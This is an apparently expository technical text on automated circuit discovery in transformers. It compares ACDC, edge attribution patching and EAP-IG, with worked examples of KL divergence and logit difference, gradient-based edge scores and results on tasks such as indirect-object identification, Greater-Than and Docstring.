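ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of forward passes grows only as fast as the number of edges, roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) were wrong to write, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, that it grows "exponentially with the number of nodes". GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads and 758 nodes, 4.8 times as many nodes as GPT-2 small. By the same counting rule, it has 810,703 edges, 25 times as many.

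Quadratic growth still makes ACDC slow. Conmy and colleagues took eight minutes to find a nine-head circuit on an A100, a data-centre GPU, using 50 prompts and only one edge from each sender to each head. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, presumably because fewer components dropped out early. *Query Circuits* (2025) reported that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds.

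Researchers have reduced the computation the greedy search needs by making each run less demanding or by testing fewer edges. *PAHQ* (2025) reduces the computation per run by using 8-bit weights for part of the network and 32-bit weights for the rest. Syed and colleagues tested fewer edges by first discarding some with a fast gradient estimate and then running ACDC on the rest. On the one task where they tried this, the combination recovered the known circuit better than the gradient estimate alone.

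### What KL divergence and logit difference each miss

The rule in step 4 also works with other measures of the output, and the choice of measure greatly affects which edges remain. The table shows the clean prediction and three possible predictions after a patch for the same example, where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the wrong one.

| Prediction | Mary | John | Other | Logit difference | KL divergence |
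|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both names lose probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.226 |
| Mary gains on John | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.074 |
| John overtakes Mary | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.073 |

When both names lose a third of their probability, Mary remains twice as probable as John, so the logit difference stays at $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The KL divergence is

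$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.243 + 0.122 - 0.139 = 0.226 .$$

A search based on logit difference would remove this edge, even though the model now gives 40% of its probability to tokens other than the two names.

The last two rows show the opposite weakness. In one, the patch makes Mary five times as probable as John, and in the other, it makes the model prefer the wrong answer. The KL divergence is almost the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the removed edge was helping or hurting the right answer, while the logit difference does.

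Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for three reasons:

- It works for any next-token prediction, because it needs no list of right and wrong answers.
- It is never negative, so any drift from the model's predictions counts against the subgraph, whatever its direction.
- A search cannot improve on the full model. If ACDC tries to keep the logit difference high, it can find a subgraph that does the task far more strongly than the model does. On the indirect-object task some small subgraphs had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for GPT-2 small on the same prompts. A subgraph like that is a poor description of the model.

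They also tried to fix the logit-difference version. One attempt tried to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising the subgraph's. This made the search unstable, and the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 in a single run. Whenever the subgraph's logit difference was above the model's, ACDC removed useful components that it would have kept if the difference had been below. Another attempt kept any edge whose removal changed the logit difference in either direction by more than the threshold. This did even worse than the simple version on the indirect-object task.

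Zhang and Nanda argue for logit difference. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The model needs this head to produce a name, but the head doesn't help it choose between Mary and John, so it shouldn't be part of the indirect-object circuit. The head's effect cancels out in the logit difference but still changes the KL divergence. On this view, the second row of the table is a success for the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda still call KL divergence a reasonable measure for finding circuits.

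Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that the logits are an almost linear function of the final residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of the repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they warn that it can rise misleadingly. If the model favours the wrong answer, a patch that only damages the model and flattens its prediction will lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement.

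KL divergence suits a search because it can test whether a subgraph still behaves like the model, while logit difference is better for explaining what an edge does for a task. Computing both adds almost no compute to a forward pass, so a researcher could select edges by KL divergence and then use logit difference to see which ones help. The circuit would still include irrelevant edges, though, because it would keep heads that only make a name more likely.

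### When the computed divergence is wrong

The KL divergence is never negative in theory, but rounding errors can make the computed value negative or inaccurate. Yang and colleagues compared edge scores from a standard circuit-finding library with more precise calculations from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. At the usual 32-bit precision, 19% of the scores for the indirect-object task were wrong in GPT-2 small and 59% were wrong in GPT-2 medium.

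This is a minor problem for ACDC. Almost all the errors were in scores below about $10^{-6}$, far below the thresholds in Conmy and colleagues' examples, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were still correct. At 16-bit precision, however, the problem is serious. In GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the 1,000 edges the library ranked highest belonged in the top 1,000. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits fixed nearly all of these errors, so it is worth doing for anyone who runs a search at low precision to save time.

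The KL divergence can also be infinite. If a token's probability in the patched run rounds down to exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) encountered this problem with Pythia-160M and reported its main results using differences in logits or probabilities instead. KL divergence is also difficult to use with gradient-based methods because its gradient is zero at the unpatched model.

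### Recovering circuits that people had found

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks for which researchers had already found a circuit by hand. They treated the edges in these circuits as correct and all other edges as incorrect, although they conceded that the circuits probably include some wrong edges and miss others. At each threshold, they calculated the proportion of correct edges that ACDC kept and the proportion of incorrect edges that it kept. Plotting one proportion against the other across many thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures how well ACDC recovered the circuit. Perfect recovery scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

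The three language tasks were the already familiar indirect-object identification, Greater-Than and Docstring. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and should choose a two-digit ending above 17. The task measure is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. In Docstring, a four-layer model with no MLPs continues a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. The comparison method in the table, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep.

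| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task measure | Subnetwork probing, KL | Subnetwork probing, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

With KL divergence, ACDC scored highest on all three tasks. With the task measures, its score fell close to chance on the indirect-object task and below chance on Greater-Than. Subnetwork probing's score fell much less on the indirect-object task and not at all on Greater-Than. ACDC's much better results with KL divergence may therefore be partly due to its removal rule, which discards any edge whose removal improves the task measure. Those removals then affect every later test.

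Other evidence on how ACDC compares with alternative methods is mixed. ACDC performed substantially better than subnetwork probing on *InterpBench* (2024), a set of 86 small transformers trained to have known circuits. But *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, notes from the interpretability research group Bau Lab, describes ACDC's results as relatively poor compared with subnetwork probing. The notes attribute ACDC's prominence mainly to its framing of circuit discovery as a task that researchers can automate and score against known circuits.

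A search can also find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights inside a network's layers, which destroyed its ability to do the task. They used each method to search for a subgraph that matched the original model. All the methods did much better on the real networks, but subnetwork probing made some progress even on the shuffled ones, which suggests that it is more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

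### The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit

The best-known ACDC result is a Greater-Than circuit with 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 edges by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described. One path runs through the first MLP to heads in the middle layers, then to late MLPs, which raise the scores of larger numbers.

This run used the difference in probability between valid and invalid endings instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585, even though that measure had an AUC of only 0.461 on the same task. The two results are compatible because the AUC covers the whole range of thresholds, while the 68-edge circuit comes from a single threshold. Conmy and colleagues also joined the points on their curves pessimistically, which lowers the AUC when there are few good points.

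The 68-edge circuit is precise but far from complete. Conmy and colleagues' version of the human-found circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered at most about a quarter of them. The result shows that ACDC can avoid wrong edges at a well-chosen threshold, but not that a researcher could have chosen that threshold without already knowing the circuit.

### Docstring: matching the human circuit or doing the task

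The Docstring experiments are the clearest case of a high recovery score that says little about behaviour. In a typical prompt, a function takes the arguments `files`, `obj`, `state`, `size`, `shape` and `option`. Its documentation has already described `state` and `size`, so the next name should be `shape`. Heimersheim and Janiak had found eight heads for this task in 2023 and suggested which edges connected them, but they had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues built that circuit and compared it with three from ACDC:

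| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Human-found edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Human-found heads with all edges between them | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC with logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

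The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one humans found and contains five of its eight heads. Two of the three missing heads did not matter on these prompts, and the third, which plays a supporting role, appeared in the larger ACDC circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak had added one head only later, to improve performance, and the search also found that head's place in the circuit.

But neither small circuit does the task. Both have negative logit differences, so on average they score a wrong argument name above the right one. The 98-edge circuit gets the right name and has a lower KL divergence than either, yet most of its edges would count as mistakes in the AUC because they are not among the 37 that humans found. It also beats the 464-edge version on both measures with about a fifth of the edges.

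Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC worked better on Docstring with the logit difference than with KL divergence, and the good performance of the 98-edge circuit is consistent with this. However, their AUC is slightly higher for KL divergence (0.982) than for the logit difference (0.972). This gap is too small to show which measure works better, especially since the reference circuit fails at the task.

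### Compiled models and missed negative heads

The two tiny transformers on which ACDC did well only with zeros came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. Researchers therefore have an exact circuit to compare against. One program calculates the proportion of "x" tokens so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. Because these models don't output probabilities, ACDC used the squared error of the output instead of KL divergence. With corrupted values, its AUC was 0.679 on the first and 0.200 on the second. With zeros, both scores rose to 1, and any threshold above zero worked.

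A likely reason is that some edges in these programs carry the same value on the clean and corrupted inputs, so their importance shows only when that value is replaced with zero. In one such case, Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC found none of the components that depend only on position.

Zeros don't suit every network, though. Switching from corrupted values to zeros lowered ACDC's AUC under KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539 on the indirect-object task and from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than. The compiled models show that ACDC can work perfectly when the replacement value suits the network, but researchers can't use them to determine which value suits a trained language model.

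The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are heads that lower the score of the right answer. ACDC missed them at every threshold when it used the logit difference, because removing a negative head raises the logit difference and the search always accepts such a removal. The logit difference can still reveal these heads, since Zhang and Nanda used it to detect both of them by patching one head at a time and looking for unusually large effects in either direction.

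KL divergence should help ACDC find negative heads, because removing one changes the model's prediction even if it makes the right answer more probable. It helped only at very low thresholds. The nine-head circuit has no negative name movers. They appeared in the 443-edge circuit, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not part of Wang and colleagues' account. Some of those extra heads may contribute to the task in ways the manual analysis missed, but ACDC can't distinguish them from heads that don't.

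## Edge attribution patching: scoring all edges from one gradient

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effects of all edges at once from a gradient. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if each number inside the network changed slightly, and existing software for training networks computes it quickly. EAP's estimate for any single edge may be poor, but ranking edges by these estimates recovered known circuits about as well as ACDC did.

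### Deriving the score

Take an edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$. Let $F_v(h)$ be the value of the output measure $M$ when $v$ receives the input $h$ and everything after $v$ runs as usual. Patching the edge adds the difference $d_u = z'_u - z_u$ to the receiver's clean input $h_v$, so the exact effect is

$$\Delta_{u \to v} = F_v(h_v + d_u) - F_v(h_v).$$

A Taylor expansion writes the first term as a series around the clean input:

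$$F_v(h_v + d_u) = F_v(h_v) + d_u^\top \nabla F_v(h_v) + \text{terms in higher powers of } d_u .$$

A first-order expansion drops the higher powers, which amounts to treating the network as a straight line near the clean input. The EAP score is what remains after subtracting $F_v(h_v)$:

$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}\right|_{\text{clean}} .$$

An edge's score is the sender's corrupted output minus its clean output, dotted with the gradient at the receiver's input. If the prompt has several tokens, the score is the sum of these dot products over all positions. The subtraction only makes sense if the positions match, so EAP needs a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

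Suppose the sender's output is $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 1)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the receiver is $(-0.5, 3)$. The difference is $(-2, 0)$, so the score is

$$(-2)(-0.5) + (0)(3) = 1.0 .$$

EAP predicts that patching this edge would raise $M$ by 1.0. If $M$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the edge was reducing the model's preference for the right answer. The output is six times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first, but the second adds nothing to the estimate because its activation does not change.

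### Two forward passes and one backward pass

A sender has only one output, so all the edges leaving it share the same difference. A receiver's input is a sum, so a small change to it has the same effect whichever sender it came from, and all the edges entering a receiver share one gradient. Adding a second sender and a second receiver to the example gives four scores from two differences and two gradients:

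| Sender's difference | Receiver with gradient $(-0.5, 3)$ | Receiver with gradient $(1.5, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(-2, 0)$ | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiver inputs, so 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges. The procedure for one pair of prompts is:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt, store the same outputs and compute $M$.
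3. Run one backward pass from $M$, which works back through the network from the output, and store the gradient at every receiver's input.
4. Take the dot product for every edge.

The gradient has to include only the influence that passes through the receiver, because the patch does not change the inputs to other components that read from the same residual stream. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, suggests picturing a separate copy of the residual stream that feeds only the receiver, and taking the gradient with respect to that copy.

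Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure requires about as much as four forward passes. Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 forward passes, roughly 8,000 times as many. Nanda also calculated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head of the larger GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. Nanda concedes that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch large parts of the model first and split up only the important ones.

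### Who introduced what

Nanda's post introduced attribution patching, which uses a gradient to approximate activation patching. The method grew out of an unfinished project at Anthropic. Most of the post is about nodes, but it also gives the formula for edges and a heatmap of scores for pairs of heads on the indirect-object task. Syed and colleagues turned the edge formula into an algorithm for finding circuits and tested it against ACDC. The algorithm averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. Arthur Conmy, one of the three authors, also led the work on ACDC.

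The two works also patch in opposite directions. Nanda mostly puts clean values into a corrupted run, whereas EAP puts corrupted values into a clean run. The scores can differ in size as well as sign, because Nanda mostly takes the gradient on the corrupted run and EAP takes it on the clean run.

Some later papers leave the corrupted activation out of the formula. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) prints the EAP score as the activation times the gradient. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it the same way and count only one forward pass. In the example above, this product is

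$$(2)(-0.5) + (1)(3) = 2.0 ,$$

and the second coordinate, which should count for nothing, now dominates. With its sign reversed, the product estimates the effect of replacing the sender's output with zero, so anyone who implements the misprinted formula is measuring a different ablation. The slip probably did no harm in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, which found its circuits with a later variant of EAP and printed that formula correctly. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, subtract in the opposite order. This only flips the sign, which doesn't matter once the edges are sorted by absolute score.

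### EAP against ACDC on three tasks

Syed and colleagues used the same three tasks as the ACDC experiments, and again treated the circuits that people had found as correct. For EAP, they used each task's measure, such as the logit difference, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero on the clean run. They ran ACDC once with the task measure and once with KL divergence.

EAP had the highest AUC on indirect-object identification and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring. EAP had the highest average AUC across the three tasks.

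EAP did surprisingly well with the task measures, given that ACDC does badly with them on two of these tasks. This is probably partly because EAP sorts edges by absolute score. On the indirect-object task, edges leaving the name movers averaged −0.09, since corrupting them hurts the right answer. Edges leaving the negative name movers averaged +0.31, so EAP ranks many of them near the top, whereas ACDC with the logit difference removes them at every threshold.

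Absolute values can't be the whole explanation, because ACDC still did badly on the indirect-object task when it kept edges with large effects in either direction. Another difference is that EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so a bad score affects only that edge. In ACDC, an early mistake changes all the later tests.

### Weak estimates on Docstring

The Docstring model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, so Syed and colleagues could compare the estimates with the real effects. They expected close agreement but found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$).

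The best-fit line for predicting the exact effect from the estimate had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone doesn't show this, because a weak correlation flattens the line whichever variable is on the horizontal axis. With the same data, the line predicting the estimate from the exact effect would have a slope of $0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51$, and by the same reasoning EAP would make edges look about half as important as they are. The two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so the problem is mostly scatter, which rescaling wouldn't fix.

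EAP greatly overestimated some edges. Syed and colleagues examined the worst case, an edge into the key input of a second-layer head, by gradually moving the signal from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference changed quickly at first and then much more slowly. The total change was small, but EAP predicted a far larger one because it assumes the initial slope stays constant. The other outliers they examined showed the same pattern, and all of them were edges from the token and position vectors at the input. Syed and colleagues suggest that a mixture of two such vectors is an abnormal input for the model, in which case its response to mixtures would be a poor guide to its response to the corrupted vector.

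### Why the ranking can survive

The AUC depends only on the order of the edges, so errors in the size of their scores matter only when they change that order. The two-layer network from the path-patching example has only six edges, so we can compare them all. As before, $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0.

| Edge | Exact effect | EAP score |
|---|---|---|
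| Input to $f_0$ | −10 | −14 |
| $f_1$ to output | −9 | −9 |
| $f_0$ to $f_1$ | −8 | −12 |
| Input to $f_1$ | −5 | −6 |
| $f_0$ to output | −2 | −2 |
| Input to output | −1 | −1 |

The gradient at $f_1$'s input is $2 \times 3 = 6$, and corrupting $f_0$ changes that input by −2, which gives the score of −12. EAP overestimates three of the six effects, by 20% to 50%, but only two edges swap ranks, and the same three edges rank highest in both columns.

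Real circuits leave even more room for error, because most edges in a language model do almost nothing on a given task. The next table compares the typical size of EAP scores inside and outside the human-found circuits, using root mean squares calculated from the means and standard deviations that Syed and colleagues report.

| Task | Inside the circuit | Outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.141 | 0.008 | 17 |
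| Greater-Than | 0.028 | 0.002 | 13 |
| Docstring | 1.053 | 0.213 | 5 |

On the indirect-object task, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three and the edge would usually still fall on the correct side of the threshold. Only six edges outside that circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The gap between the scores of edges inside and outside the circuit is narrowest on Docstring, the one task where EAP did worse than ACDC. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if the ranking depends on that gap.

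Some of EAP's errors may be useful. Nanda points out that when a name mover fails and a backup head takes over, exact patching shows little net effect. But the output can change partway between the clean and corrupted values, and a gradient can pick up this local change. EAP may then mark the name mover as important, and a person drawing the circuit would probably include it too.

Exact effects are also an imperfect standard for judging EAP. Mueller and colleagues built circuits from exact single-edge effects and from EAP scores, then measured how far the circuits departed from the full model's behaviour across many circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02 and EAP 0.03. In Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 0.5 billion parameters, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP 0.15. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples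 because it is slow, which may explain some of this gap. They also note that both methods score each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

Hanna and colleagues found something similar when they compared EAP with EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients from several points. EAP's ranking was closer to the exact ranking, yet EAP-IG often found better circuits, so matching single-edge effects more closely does not guarantee a better circuit.

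How well the estimates rank components varies by model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared estimated and exact rankings of attention heads using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B, so about 68% and 86% of pairs of heads, respectively, were in the right order. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, selecting the heads with the highest estimates, up to the size of the known circuit, recovered 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest. The missing head was 4.11, one of Wang and colleagues' previous-token heads, which ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by estimate because the gradient understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

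The agreement can also disappear. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in two models that control robots from images and text, scoring components instead of edges. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A good result in one model is therefore little reason to trust the estimates in another, so it makes sense to patch a sample of components exactly before relying on the estimates for the rest.

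### Filtering with EAP before a slower search

Nanda intended attribution patching to generate hypotheses, and exact patching to check the highest-scoring candidates. Syed and colleagues applied the same idea to whole circuits by filtering edges with EAP and then running ACDC on those that remained, trying a range of thresholds for each step. The combination beat EAP alone on Docstring, so they recommended that future experiments run EAP first.

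EAP and ACDC complement each other well. If EAP discards 90% of the edges in GPT-2 small, ACDC has at most about 3,250 left to test. ACDC can then use KL divergence, which EAP cannot, and remove edges whose importance EAP overestimated. But it can't restore an edge that EAP discarded.

The main risk in the first step is therefore false negatives, which are important edges or components that get low scores. *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) also proposed using gradient estimates as a filter before exact patching, and found two kinds of failure that lead to significant false negatives. It also introduced a way to bound the probability that any remain. Without such a check, a loose first threshold is safest, since keeping an unnecessary edge adds only one more test, while an important edge dropped at this step is never recovered.

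Gu and colleagues used a loose EAP filter before edge pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. They tested it on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed in every case:

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
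| EAP, then edge pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

Combining EAP with edge pruning took 46% less time than edge pruning alone but gave slightly worse circuits. It was still far slower than EAP alone, because edge pruning took up nearly all the time. Gu and colleagues tested the combination on only one task and one model, and did not tune the EAP threshold.

Their clearest evidence for a loose filter comes from the S-inhibition heads. EAP alone lost some of these heads when it had to remove most edges, while the combination kept all four. EAP may have lost them because their edge scores varied so little. The standard deviation was 0.046, the lowest of the six classes of head Syed and colleagues examined, compared with 0.285 for the name movers. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer only through the name movers, and each edge carries a small share of the effect.

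Later work also gives a reason not to skip the slower search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. Makou and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring edges, chosen one by one, may not connect into a working circuit. The 2023 comparison could not have revealed this problem because its AUC measured only whether a method found the same edges as people had.

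*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact patching to improve the gradient estimates themselves. It patches a few cases exactly, learns how the estimates tend to err, and corrects the estimates for other components on the same prompt or for the same component on other prompts. This could keep components that a filter would have discarded. The method still estimates each component's effect in isolation, and the paper warns that accurate estimates of this kind don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

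## Where the gradient misjudges an edge, and how it is corrected

EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge from the slope of the output at the clean input. That slope can be zero even when the patch would change the output a lot. This happens to individual edges when the network's response has saturated, and to every edge when the output measure is the KL divergence. EAP-IG, which averages gradients from several points, handles both cases. Other corrections deal with errors from attention, normalisation or the curvature of the network.

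### A flat slope at the clean input

A response has saturated when it no longer changes with its input. Suppose the output measure depends on a signal $z$ as

$$L(z) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - z),$$

with a clean value of $z = 2$ and a corrupted value of $z = 0$. $L$ rises until $z$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Patching takes $L$ from 1 to 0, so the exact change is −1. EAP multiplies the difference in the signal, −2, by the slope at the clean value, which is 0. Its score is therefore 0, and the edge looks irrelevant.

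This is the OR gate from Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer, with $z$ as the sum of the two heads' outputs. Both heads are on, so a small change in either doesn't affect the gate's output, and EAP scores both as zero. The opposite error occurs when the slope is steep at the clean input but soon levels off, as it did for the edges that EAP overestimated on Docstring.

### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

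KL divergence compares the patched model's predictions with the original ones. Before any patch, the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero.

To see what remains, let a patch add $\eta_t$ to the logit of each token $t$. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the patched one, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \log\sum_t P(t)\,e^{\eta_t} - \sum_t P(t)\,\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_P(\eta) + \text{terms in higher powers of } \eta .$$

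The first-order parts of the two sums cancel, so the leading term is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. Because this term is quadratic in these changes, removing the second of two identical edges in the ACDC example raised the divergence more than removing the first.

In that example, removing one edge lowers Mary's logit by 0.2, which gives a leading term of $\tfrac12 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.0048$. Removing both edges gives 0.0192. These are close to the exact divergences of 0.005 and 0.020. EAP keeps only the first-order term, so its estimate is zero in both cases.

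### EAP-IG: averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, a method from 2017 for finding which parts of an input a model's output depends on. Instead of one gradient at the clean input, EAP-IG averages gradients at $m$ points on a straight line from the corrupted to the clean input:

$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}\right|_{\,z'_0 + \frac{k}{m}(z_0 - z'_0)} .$$

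Here $z_0$ and $z'_0$ are the initial token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Each of the $m$ runs feeds the model a blend of these vectors, because the words themselves can't be averaged. With $m = 1$ the only point is the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP.

In the saturation example, five steps put $z$ at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is

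$$(0 - 2) \times 0.4 = -0.8 .$$

The exact change is −1, and the score approaches it as the number of steps grows.

EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable, because the model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the clean prompt, so the slope at the blended prompt isn't zero. If Mary's logit falls evenly along the path, by a total of 0.4 between the clean and corrupted prompts, five steps give a score of 0.016, compared with an exact divergence of 0.020. For any purely quadratic response, five steps recover 80% of the true value. The shortfall is the same proportion for every edge, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

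With $m$ steps, EAP-IG needs $m$ forward and backward passes, where EAP needs one of each. Hanna and colleagues tried from 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on Greater-Than, but all the larger numbers gave similar results, and they settled on five. Integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 steps. They suggest that fewer are enough here because the clean and corrupted prompts are already similar, or because finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral. The extra time is small. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scoring every edge of GPT-2 small on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG.

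### Blending inputs or blending activations

Blending the input changes every activation in the network at once. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed keeping the clean prompt instead and blending only a single component's output between its corrupted and clean values.

The two can disagree completely. In the OR gate example, each head's output goes from 1 to 0. If the blended prompt moves both heads together, their sum runs through the same five points as before, and each head scores $-1 \times 0.4 = -0.4$. If only one head moves while the other stays at 1, the sum never falls below 1, so the slope is zero throughout and the head scores 0. Zero is the correct effect of patching one head alone. So EAP-IG with blended inputs doesn't converge on the exact single-edge effect, however many steps it takes. Its scores include the effects of other components changing at the same time, which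 helps here because it finds both heads.

Blending activations is also slower. The calculation is correct only for components that work in parallel, so it has to repeat the $m$ runs for each block of attention heads and each MLP. GPT-2 small has 24 of these in total, so five steps take about 120 runs instead of five. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, the slower version's circuits were about as faithful as the faster version's.

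Both versions multiply the average gradient by the total change in the sender's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this isn't quite right for blended inputs, because an activation may change a lot over one part of the path and hardly at all over another. A stricter method, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation over that step and adds up the products. EAP-IG comes close to conductance only when activations change at a fairly steady rate.

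Hanna and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, suggested by Neel Nanda, which averages two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. It did nearly as well as either of the other methods, and EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. The two-gradient average is exact for a quadratic response and gives 0.020 in the KL example, so most of the benefit of EAP-IG may come from including the gradient at the corrupted prompt.

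### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching in GPT-2 small. They scaled faithfulness so that 1 is the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. They looked for circuits that reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

| Task | Example | EAP-IG against EAP | Exact patching |
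|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Similar, both level off near 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Similar, both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → above 41 | About 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | At least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear advantage |
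| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Faithful at sizes where EAP scores zero | Also faithful |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | Much higher, with a growing gap | Below EAP-IG with KL |

EAP-IG was clearly better than EAP on four tasks and about level on two. On the indirect-object task, the most studied in the field, exact patching still did much better than EAP-IG when measured by logit difference, though not when measured by KL divergence. Averaging gradients therefore doesn't remove all of EAP's errors.

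The subject-verb case shows how much one edge can matter. EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which every other method ranked highly and which a faithful circuit needs. EAP also chose many heads with no incoming edges. When Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were left empty. EAP's circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

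On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit of that size was only half as faithful. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because circuits from exact patching scored lower. The EAP-IG circuit may score well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

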